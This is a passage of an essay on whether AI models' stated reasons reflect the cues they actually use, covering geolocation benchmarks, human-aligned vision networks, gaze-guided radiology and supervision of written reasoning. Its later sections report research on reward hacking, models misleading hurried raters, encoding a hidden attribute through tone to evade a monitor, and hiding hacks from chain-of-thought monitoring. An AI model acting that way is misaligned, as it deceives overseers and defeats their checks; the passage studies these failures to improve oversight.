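Fast perceptual judgments are harder to correct. A recruiter can look up how much experience each applicant has, but a GeoGuessr player who claims to go by the vegetation can't choose not to see the dull colours of an older camera, and may not know that those colours affect the guess. Recognition also leaves no steps for the player to inspect and correct.

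Peters answers that experts can educate their intuitions. Many quick judgments began as rules that a teacher explained and the expert practised until they became automatic, and the expert may since have forgotten the reasons. This fits a player who learned road bollards from flashcards, but not one who absorbed Kyrgyzstan's autumn look over hundreds of rounds, because nobody ever examined that cue and approved it. A radiologist who promised to judge only the lungs could cover the hospital's stamp, but would first have to suspect that the stamp was affecting their judgment.

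Even where Peters is right, the explanation of the original decision is still false. Experts who write training data usually explain decisions they have already made, so becoming more consistent later would not make those explanations true.

### Could training make models keep to their reasons?

Peters writes about systems with separate programs for deciding and explaining. A language model does both, and its earlier text is part of the input for its next words, so a reason it gives early in a conversation can influence its later answers. This effect ends with the conversation unless developers train the model on that conversation.

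Developers could try to make the effect last. Suppose a model says it diagnosed pneumonia from the appearance of the lungs. Its developers could show it the same scan with another hospital's stamp and reward it only if the diagnosis stayed the same. Over many cases, this should make the model more likely to decide the way it says it does, even if it has nothing like a person's fear of criticism.

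The model might instead learn to change its explanations, for example by giving reasons too vague to test. A model that openly relied on the stamp could also pass, since its diagnosis would change with the stamp just as its explanation implied. Rewarding this consistency would make explanations more faithful without making the reasons better. Developers would also have to think of the stamp before they could test for it, as with any test that removes an artifact. Still, Peters's argument doesn't show that models could never acquire this property.

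### Step labels and expert explanations as ground truth

Poor self-knowledge does little harm to step labels in mathematics, where labellers can check each step independently. In other fields, they may have to rely mostly on their sense of which reasons are plausible. In the job-applicant experiment, people who had never seen the file had almost the same sense of this as those who had. Several labellers may therefore approve the same step because they share a theory of how such decisions work. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the reason influenced an expert's decision, and even weaker evidence that it influenced a model's.

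Experts' explanations mislead most by what they omit. Suppose radiologists rely partly on the hospital's stamp on an X-ray but write only about the lungs. A model trained on their diagnoses and explanations could learn to match both, using the stamp to make its diagnoses but mentioning only the lungs in its explanations. If a benchmark scored those explanations by their overlap with the radiologists', the model would gain nothing by accurately reporting that it used the stamp.

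Developers can get better explanations by having experts think aloud as they decide, before they learn the right answer and without anyone asking them why. They can also give each expert enough cases for a lens-model analysis. In the studies Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people made 88 judgments each on average. If the weights an expert states agree with those inferred from the analysis, the explanations are a reasonable guide to how that expert uses the recorded cues. If they disagree, developers should change the disputed cue and see whether the expert's answer changes. Either way, the cues that experts mention are worth testing in the model.

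## Whether agreement with experts predicts accuracy and robustness

Agreement with an expert can't show which cues a model uses unless we already know which cues the expert uses. But if the models that most resemble people are also the most accurate, or lose the least accuracy when conditions change, developers could still use resemblance to choose between models without knowing why it predicts performance.

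### How closely models match the champions' evidence

Talreja and colleagues built a benchmark from three GeoGuessr champions' explanations of 500 scenes. All three players explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, for a total of 800 explanations. Each explanation is a list of observations, such as the shape of a bollard or the colour of the soil, usually with the region each observation points to.

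To compare a model's list with an expert's, a language model acts as judge. It gives each of the model's points a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches something on the expert's list, and the average is the *precision*. Then it scores each of the expert's points against the model's list, and that average is the *recall*. The overlap score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

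With a precision of 50 and a recall of 40, F1 is about 44. A point about vegetation gets no credit if the expert wrote only about roads, even if both points are true of the country. The benchmark calculates F1 for each explanation and then averages the results, so the overlap scores below can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns.

| Solver | Precision | Recall | Overlap (F1) | Right country |
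|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions, compared with one another | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Text model told the location but shown no picture | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |

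Overlap and accuracy have a correlation of 0.92 across all nine models in the benchmark. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the gap between large commercial models and small open-weight ones. Among the five commercial models, the correlation is −0.51. Five models are far too few to show that agreement lowers accuracy, but GPT-4.1 has the highest overlap of the five and the lowest accuracy. Its lead in overlap over Gemini 3 Pro is larger than sampling error would explain, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are 42.3 to 45.1 for GPT-4.1 and 38.8 to 41.6 for Gemini 3 Pro.

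Gemini 3 Pro has the highest precision of any model, only three points below the champions', meaning that most of the clues it cited were ones an expert would cite. Covering fewer of the expert's clues lowered its score, but that is a poor reason to rank it lower. The experts' lists were never meant to be exhaustive, and one distinctive bollard may be enough to identify a country.

The champions nearly always name the right country, but their explanations score only 57 when compared with one another. Harsh scoring alone doesn't explain this, because the judge gave paraphrases of an expert's explanation 98. Two excellent players can apparently reach the same answer from different evidence, so there is no single expert line of reasoning for a model to match.

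### What the overlap score rewards

The experts' explanations include camera and coverage cues as a separate category, so a higher agreement score could mean that a model relies more on artifacts. When an expert relied on the Street View car, a model that recognised the soil gets no credit for it. This probably affects the averages only slightly, because the experts cited infrastructure and vegetation most often.

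Talreja and colleagues also tried a judge that is given the picture and checks each of a model's claims against it. They told this judge to count claims about camera technology as true whenever it couldn't verify them from the image. The rule stops the judge from penalising correct claims it can't check, but it also lets a model make up a camera generation without penalty. The researchers used the text-only judge for the scores in the table because its ratings correlated better with those of human graders (0.69, compared with 0.50 for the judge given the picture). Without the picture, the text-only judge can't detect when a model describes a road sign that isn't there.

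Even the human graders did not check whether a cue supports the location. Under their guidelines, two explanations that both mention white outer lines match, even if one links the lines to Africa and the other to the Middle East. In one Czech scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design. If an expert had cited the same post as Czech, a grader following the guidelines would have counted the two explanations as agreeing. A model can therefore score well by mentioning the same cues as an expert, even if it is wrong about what they indicate.

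The experts also had some evidence that the models lacked. For instance, they occasionally used the game's compass to work out the hemisphere, but the models had no compass. Part of the 13-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the champions may come from such differences.

### Recognising the place before explaining it

In the Georgia Tech article, James Hays supports the conjecture that models recognise the place first and look for evidence afterwards. He points out that when models invent a feature of the scene, it often fits the correct country. A sign that isn't in the picture can't have helped a model find the answer, so the simplest explanation is that the model had already chosen the country and then described what one would usually see there.

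The small models' results fit this view. They identified the right country for 58 to 69 percent of the scenes, but their overlap scores were between 22 and 29, not far above the score of the text model, which was given no pictures. Their explanations mostly left out whatever allowed them to recognise most of the countries.

In another example, from Talreja and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 placed a scene in North Dakota, then in Kharkiv, Ukraine, after the researchers shrank the picture to 256 by 256 pixels. It cited overhead power lines both times, so that cue can't have decided between the two answers. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that models lose small details when they encode an image. The two readings could both be true, and one scene isn't enough to settle the matter.

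The experts' explanations may hide some recognition too. They were instructed to follow their actual thought process but avoid referring to themselves, replacing "The grass reminds me of X" with "The grass is typical of X". This rewording presents the player's recognition as evidence. A champion who knew the place at a glance would still have produced a list of reasons, and a model trained or graded on these lists would learn the format without learning how the champion decided.

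Writing the lists may have changed how the players work. Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, told Georgia Tech that the exercise had led to more methodical practice. This slightly supports Peters's idea that people come to act on the reasons they give, though it is one player's own report.

Models have become better at geolocation since this benchmark. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested current models for the investigative group Bellingcat on 52 photographs that had never appeared online, so the models could not use artifacts from Google's cameras to identify the location. The best models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. These models can do well without Street View's artifacts, but measuring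 how much the artifacts add would require testing them on Street View images of the same places.

### Models that see the same similarities as people

Vision researchers have studied agreement at a deeper level than explanations, by comparing which pictures networks and people treat as similar. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of the picture, and two pictures count as similar if their numbers are close. Researchers can compare these similarities with people's judgments of the same pictures. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were more accurate but did not consistently match people's similarity judgments more closely.

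Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that both very high and very low agreement with people would help a network learn from a few examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a chair?" The student interprets each answer through its own sense of similarity. If teacher and student disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer carries this much usable information, in bits:

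*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When the student and teacher disagree on 10 percent of the questions, *C* is 0.53, and the student needs about two answers to gain one bit. At 30 percent, *C* is 0.12 and the student needs more than eight. At 50 percent, the answers give the student no information. At 90 percent, *C* is 0.53 again, because a student who nearly always disagrees with the teacher can reverse the teacher's answers.

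They then compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of pictures that differ from the networks' training data, for the five networks most like people, the five closest to the average and the five least like people.

| Test pictures | Most like people | Average | Least like people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
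| Paintings, toys and other renditions of objects | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most human-like networks did best, and the least human-like came second. Two other measures of similarity gave the same order. The most human-like networks were also best at learning new categories from a few examples.

Comparing groups of five exaggerates the effect, because the networks in each group may also differ in size and general quality. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between a network's distance from average human-likeness and its accuracy on these pictures was between 0.11 and 0.24. Human-likeness was a better predictor of how well a network learned from a single example, accounting for about 20 percent of the variation. That is a lot for one measure, but a developer who used it to choose a network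 would often choose wrongly.

The success of the least human-like networks is also harder to explain than the theory suggests. In the theory, the worst case is a network whose similarity judgments are unrelated to people's, so that it disagrees with them half the time. To benefit from low agreement, a network would have to disagree systematically, more than half the time. But the middle group in the experiment consists of networks whose agreement is average for this collection, which may be far from 50 percent. Every network in the BEiT family had very low agreement and learned well from few examples, so the pattern may partly reflect how particular families of networks work.

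The benefits also depended on the subject matter. Human-likeness, measured on photographs of natural scenes and everyday objects, predicted learning less well for small grey images of clothing, and even less well for handwritten digits. For problems such as protein folding, Sucholutsky and Griffiths think networks should match the underlying physical laws rather than human judgments of similarity, which are of little help there.

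### Making a network more human-like

A correlation between human-likeness and robustness across trained networks can't establish that one causes the other. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues made existing networks more human-like and measured what changed.

They began with experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted one large network, the teacher, to reproduce these choices and how uncertain people were about them. The researchers then used the teacher to judge many more picture triplets from ImageNet and trained other networks to match its judgments. A penalty for changing too much kept these networks from losing what they had already learned.

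One of the networks originally represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, because of their texture, colour or background. After the training, it represented them as similar to other animals. This looks much like the removal of a shortcut. Many photographs of lizards have a green background, but that cue doesn't help when the lizard is on a rock.

The adjusted networks were also better at learning categories from a single example of each, improving in 32 of 40 comparisons. They did better on tests where the new pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and has to recognise others. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on the ordinary photographs that most networks misclassify.

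This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the networks. But it concerns a very basic kind of human knowledge. A lizard belongs with other animals in every setting, and a person needs no expertise to know it. The networks also learned the common view rather than any one person's. On comparisons between broadly different things, they matched the majority's answer 66 to 69 percent of the time, while an individual person matched the rest of the group 62 percent of the time. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgment has many flaws, so perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

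### Training guided by radiologists' eyes

Experts' gaze can also guide which parts of an image a network uses. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, recorded where a radiologist with ten years' experience looked while reading 410 mammograms. They divided each image into 196 squares, gave every layer of the network the 49 that the radiologist had looked at most, and gave the rest only to the last layer.

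When the radiologist's gaze was used to choose the 49 squares, accuracy rose from 83.1 to 92.8 percent, which is eight more correct answers on a test set of about 83 pictures. A network of an older type scored 91.6 percent without the radiologist's help, one correct answer fewer. But the radiologist's gaze does seem to have contained useful information, because accuracy stayed at 83.1 percent when the researchers used the network's own attention to choose the squares instead.

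The result depended on how the researchers used the gaze data. When they kept one solid block around the spot the radiologist had looked at most, accuracy fell to 79.5 percent, below the unguided network's. On a second dataset, which contained chest X-rays read by three radiologists, the original method raised accuracy from 81.2 to 85.6 percent but did not improve the network's ability to rank diseased scans above healthy ones.

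Ma and colleagues checked whether the guidance removed shortcuts by inspecting heat maps of the areas that influenced each network's decision. They judged the guided network's map clearly better in 264 of the 410 cases. In 151 of these, it corrected a mistake, such as focusing on the edge of the background instead of breast tissue. This is weaker evidence than a test with the artifacts removed, because the researchers assessed the maps by eye and a heat map is only an approximate explanation of a network's decision.

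The researchers may have created the shortcut when they cropped the images. They cropped each mammogram with a mass to an area that contained it, but cropped normal ones at random, which would be more likely to include the edge of the breast. An edge might then have predicted a normal result. If so, the radiologist's gaze protected the network from an artifact of the cropping. Testing the network on uncropped images could check this.

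A recent experiment had mixed results on whether such guidance helps on images from elsewhere. In *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), eight experts repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays. During training, the researchers hid the areas that the experts hadn't looked at, and then tested the network on complete images. Guidance from any panel of several experts raised a standard measure of classification by 5.3 to 7.5 points, but no single expert's gaze produced a reliable gain.

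The researchers then tested the networks on two outside collections without further training. On one, all four panels improved results by 1.9 to 4.2 points on a ranking measure. On the other, no panel made a reliable difference, and networks guided by single experts did 1.4 points worse on average than the unguided network. Copying one expert's eye movements probably copies that person's habits too, and a panel averages some of them out. But averaging can't remove a habit the whole panel shares. If all eight experts glanced at a hospital's stamp, the stamp would stay visible during training whichever panel the researchers used.

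Some researchers treat agreement in eye movements as a mark of quality. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) presents GazeX, a model trained on radiologists' gaze and reasoning. It inspects chest X-rays in an order and pattern that match radiologists' about as closely as radiologists match one another. The paper cites this in support of a system whose output doctors review, and a familiar order of inspection may well make reviewing easier. But the reviewer can't tell from that order what decided the diagnosis. Similarly, the family doctors who were asked about their prescribing could report which information they had looked up, but not which had affected their decisions.

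### Details that radiologists ignore

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, tested directly whether networks and radiologists use the same details in breast-screening examinations. They blurred the images, because if blurring changes a reader's decisions, the reader must have been using fine detail. Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, each shown at one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe, chosen at random for each radiologist. No radiologist saw the same examination twice, because they might have remembered it. Five networks read every examination at every level.

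The researchers analysed two kinds of cancer sign separately. Blurring microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, made both radiologists and networks perform worse. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger and less sharply confined. Blurring these had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less able to distinguish cancer from harmless tissue. The networks were therefore using fine detail that the radiologists ignored. When the researchers combined the two kinds of sign, radiologists and networks appeared equally sensitive to blur, so a single overall measure of agreement would have hidden this difference.

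In a second experiment, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious areas in each picture from 120 of the examinations. The researchers then blurred only the inside of these areas, only the outside, or the whole picture. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside affected the networks about as much as blurring everything. Much of the detail the networks relied on was in areas the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

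When Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred pictures, the networks distinguished cancer from harmless tissue about as well as those trained on unblurred ones. The fine detail was therefore unnecessary, and more robust cues were available. This doesn't show that the original networks had learned an artifact, because an unnecessary cue can still be a genuine sign of disease. The comparison also included only 30 cancers that appeared as soft tissue lesions, and the researchers didn't identify what the fine detail was.

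Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms filtered to remove coarse structure. Some of the mammograms came from women whose breasts looked normal at the time but who developed cancer two to three years later. Two of the four filters made the radiologists better at identifying these early cases, while the other two reduced their performance across all the mammograms. Still, the experiment suggests that early cancer leaves traces in the fine texture of the tissue that radiologists don't normally use. A network that detected such traces would disagree with radiologists because it used information they didn't. Testing the network on mammograms from different machines would help distinguish these traces from artifacts of the equipment.

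### When human cues are worth copying

Copying human experts seems to help when their cues remain useful in new settings and the model's own cues don't. Makino and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical ink marks with melanoma. Its false alarm rate rose by 40 percent on external data. Dermatologists know that ink isn't a symptom, so training the classifier to focus on the skin itself would probably have made it more reliable.

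*VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (2025) reports a similar problem in geolocation. Models often place modern urban scenes in developed countries when the pictures come from developing ones, and make the opposite mistake with rural scenes. The average error of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was 399 kilometres for cities in developed countries and 806 kilometres for cities in developing ones. Prosperity is a poor cue because it varies widely within countries. In the example Georgia Tech describes, Casapu told Galicia from northern Portugal by its flat, wide signposts, which are common in Spain but not in Portugal. A model that learned to use signposts would have a more stable cue. But many people also associate wealth with modern buildings, and models learn from what people write and photograph, so the wrong human examples could strengthen the mistake.

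A model that copies an expert's unstable cue will fail where the expert fails. The camera car, for example, is an unstable cue for locating phone pictures. If experts give a valid cue too much weight, as the emergency doctors did with chest pain, a model that copies them will repeat the error in every hospital that uses it.

To decide whether to train a network to use radiologists' cue instead of its own, a developer would need to know how accurate each cue is in different hospitals and where the patients will come from. Suppose the network's own cue gives the right diagnosis for 90 percent of patients at the hospital where it was trained but only 60 percent elsewhere, while the radiologists' cue is right for 80 percent at the first hospital and 78 percent elsewhere. Training the network to use the radiologists' cue lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points at the first hospital and raises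 it by 18 points elsewhere. If *s* is the share of patients from other hospitals, the change raises overall accuracy when 18*s* is greater than 10(1 − *s*), or when more than about 36 percent of patients come from elsewhere.

The network's own cue would look better on data from the first hospital alone. The developer can learn that the radiologists' cue is more robust only by testing both at other hospitals, and a developer who can do that no longer needs agreement with radiologists as a substitute for those tests. Human guidance is more valuable earlier, when there is too little data for a network to learn which cues are robust. The clearest gains came under these conditions, with one example of each category or a few hundred mammograms.

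## What supervising a model's reasoning does to its shortcuts

The researchers who guided a network with a radiologist's gaze could control which parts of an image it used. Developers who supervise a language model's written reasoning have less control, because they score the text and training changes whatever produced it. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia partly from the hospital's stamp on the X-ray, and its developers start to reward reasoning that radiologists approve of.

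The model may *copy* a shortcut from the radiologists. If they rely on the stamp themselves and approve steps that cite it, the model will learn to rely on it more. Approval may also *remove* the shortcut, so that the model diagnoses from the lungs alone. Or it may *hide* the shortcut, so that the model still uses the stamp but stops mentioning it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training may just make sentences about the stamp rarer. If the reasoning mentions only the lungs, developers can't tell whether the shortcut is gone or hidden without changing the stamp and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

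### Copying what raters like

The older evidence on copying comes from people who rated whole answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, then asked people to mark the errors. Raters tended to overlook factual errors when the answer was assertive. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. A model can learn an assertive tone, which is a proxy for accuracy, without becoming more accurate.

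Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after training on rewards modelled on human judgment. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each result was correct. After training, the models were more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong results that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change, at least when raters are in a hurry.

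Developers have long since replaced these models, and people now read a much smaller share of what models write in training. Learned reward models and language-model judges do much of the scoring. Yang and colleagues warn that such feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A model and its evaluator may then adapt to each other while performance by any independent measure stagnates or declines. A judge that has learned people's preference for assertive prose can apply it to far more answers than human raters could read.

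Models also copy the content of human judgments. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write clinical cases of the kind medical teachers use. Some diseases are more common in some groups, as sarcoidosis is among Black Americans, but GPT-4's cases exaggerated such links. This is the same mistake the emergency doctors made with chest pain, giving too much weight to a cue that carries real information. The study can't show whether GPT-4 picked up the exaggeration from textbooks, people who rated its answers, or both.

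The more recent *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for human mistakes in logic. It uses the theory that when premises leave several possibilities open, people keep a list of them and drop those that match new information less well. In one example, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60 percent of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. They use the match between the two kings as a proxy for what follows logically and drop the second possibility, although John could have his queen while Sally happens to hold a king.

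The researchers generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts that people will commit a fallacy, put them into invented settings such as an alchemist's laboratory, and gave them to 38 models. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted human ones (ρ = 0.360). Many models also made fewer of these errors when the researchers reversed the order of the premises, as people do.

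The study gives some reason to doubt that training on approval produced the fallacies, even though people's votes determine the ratings. The share of human-like errors also rose with the amount of computation used in training (ρ = 0.489, for the 19 models with estimates), and models may acquire the fallacies from human writing, which they learn from long before anyone rates them. The correlation of 0.36 is also modest, accounting for about 13 percent of the variation in the models' ranks. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would have to train one model twice, with and without people approving its steps, and compare the errors.

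### Approving a step before its results are known

Approval can also remove an unwanted strategy, depending on how training uses it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied multi-step reward hacks, in which an early step looks harmless but leads to reward later.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming task, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote the program. Another language model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the test cases it passed, so Gemini could cheat by writing test cases that were correct but trivial.

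Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise the reward for the current step plus the rewards expected later:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA, trains each action only on

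*r*₁ + *A*

where *A* is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose nobody scores coverage, so trivial and thorough test cases both earn 1.0, and the program then earns 1.0 on the trivial ones but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. In ordinary training with *γ* = 1, trivial test cases are worth 2.0 and thorough ones 1.6, so training favours the trivial ones. Under MONA both are worth 1.0, and the program's later score doesn't affect which test cases the model learns to write.

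The results were much as we would expect from this arithmetic. Ordinary training produced simple test cases and high measured scores, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. MONA produced better programs, though their measured scores were lower. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these tasks for training to improve it. They think the instruction subtly affected what it learned.

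Both methods gave the same steps the same scores, so scoring the steps did not by itself prevent the hack. Ordinary training was already a form of process supervision, and the hack disappeared only when the researchers stopped the later reward from influencing the earlier step.

### The loan officer's tone of voice

In another experiment from the same study, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time.

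Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary was favorable and cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When an otherwise identical application described her as English, the summary was cautious and described her margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration. In the invented data, the bank should accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one.

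The monitor detected almost nothing under either training method, with an average penalty below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the right answer. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed about the same. This artifact-removed test could therefore distinguish a hidden shortcut from an absent one, which the monitor had failed to do.

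One training run suggests that the penalty did not cause the secrecy. The researchers had reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still left it out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality from the beginning, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

They also tried replacing the overseer's judgment with a forecast based on results. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary earned the reward for that decision. The tone of the summaries soon conveyed nationality again. Math-Shepherd's step labels also depend on outcomes, so they could reward shortcuts in the same way.

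### What removing a shortcut costs

On the biased loan data, the MONA model did about as well as a model can without using nationality. The ordinary model scored higher by using it, so a bank that looked only at scores would have picked the wrong model. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar loss elsewhere, since a model trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward, and some of what it gives up may be valuable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it.

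MONA also doesn't help with hacks that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that checks for the expected test cases and returns the stored answers. MONA also leaves the model with an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer, which is how Wen and colleagues' models misled their raters. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and they don't recommend it for current ones.

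Their third experiment used a toy world where an agent must push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. An agent can score twice by parking a block in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned this trick, but a fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, but they still found a setting at which it did so without cheating.

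The approval in that experiment came from a policy already known to behave properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced it with approval from a learned classifier, which is closer to what developers would have. The agents never blocked the camera, but they also lost much of their ability to do the task. These were short pilot runs in one toy environment, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other settings. The absence of hacks is less impressive alongside such a loss, because an agent that does very little will seldom cheat.

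### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that accidentally led a model to hide more of its shortcuts. A penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

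Suppose the run began with 1,000 hacks, and the rise in hack-like features reflects a 26 percent rise in hacks, to 1,260. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while acknowledged ones fell from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought the penalty was working, although total hacks had increased and unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

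Google compared this with a similar run after engineers had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning can produce hacking without any penalty on the reasoning. The affected run was also small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

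Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if the evaluators judged cheating by what the models did, but a count based on what the models wrote could have fallen for the same reason as Google's.

### Hiding without a penalty on the reasoning

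In 2025, OpenAI proposed keeping a model's reasoning out of the scoring process, after finding that training against a monitor of the reasoning can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this remedy is incomplete, for two reasons. First, a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. Second, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each problem.

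In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated in a particular way. The model then left this out of its reasoning too, even though the information was relevant to completing the task. The researchers used toy environments and describe the results as early.

Developers also make mistakes in carrying out the remedy. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a different error had already affected fewer than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's episodes. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to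 the reward would probably have revealed the larger error. A sample of that size would miss an error in 8 percent of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries (0.92¹⁰⁰), but it would find the smaller error at most once in about 100 tries.

A better way to check whether reasoning affects the reward, as Redwood also suggests, is to change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the reward changes. Developers can do this at scale without reading anything.

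Redwood's post doesn't claim that these accidents did much damage. One of its writers guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but mainly because they don't separate thinking sharply from answering, so training on their answers also affects their thinking, rather than because of these accidents. The writer also expects such training to do more to discourage models from writing down their reasoning when they don't need to than to improve their ability to reason without writing. If so, the easiest shortcuts, such as relying on the stamp on an X-ray, will be the first to disappear from the written reasoning.

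Models leave many shortcuts out of their stated reasoning even if no one has trained them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) report an Anthropic experiment with planted hints, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only a quarter of the hints it used. Training a model with rewards for correct answers made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder one. In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for wrong answers that a hint pointed to, and did not penalise it for mentioning the hint. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of six such environments it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

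Google's model, by contrast, mentioned almost 89 percent of its hacks before the penalty took effect. The task may explain part of the difference, since following a hint takes much less reasoning than working out how to cheat. Disclosure rates from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, and a change within one training run, such as Google's, is more informative than any single rate.

### Learning medicine and learning the examiner

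Suppose two medical students both do well in their examinations, one by learning medicine and the other mostly by learning what the examiner rewards. If the examiner sets good questions, nobody can tell the students apart by their marks. But if a rumour goes round that the examiner gives extra marks for mentioning rare diseases, the second student will start to mention them, while the first will carry on much as before.

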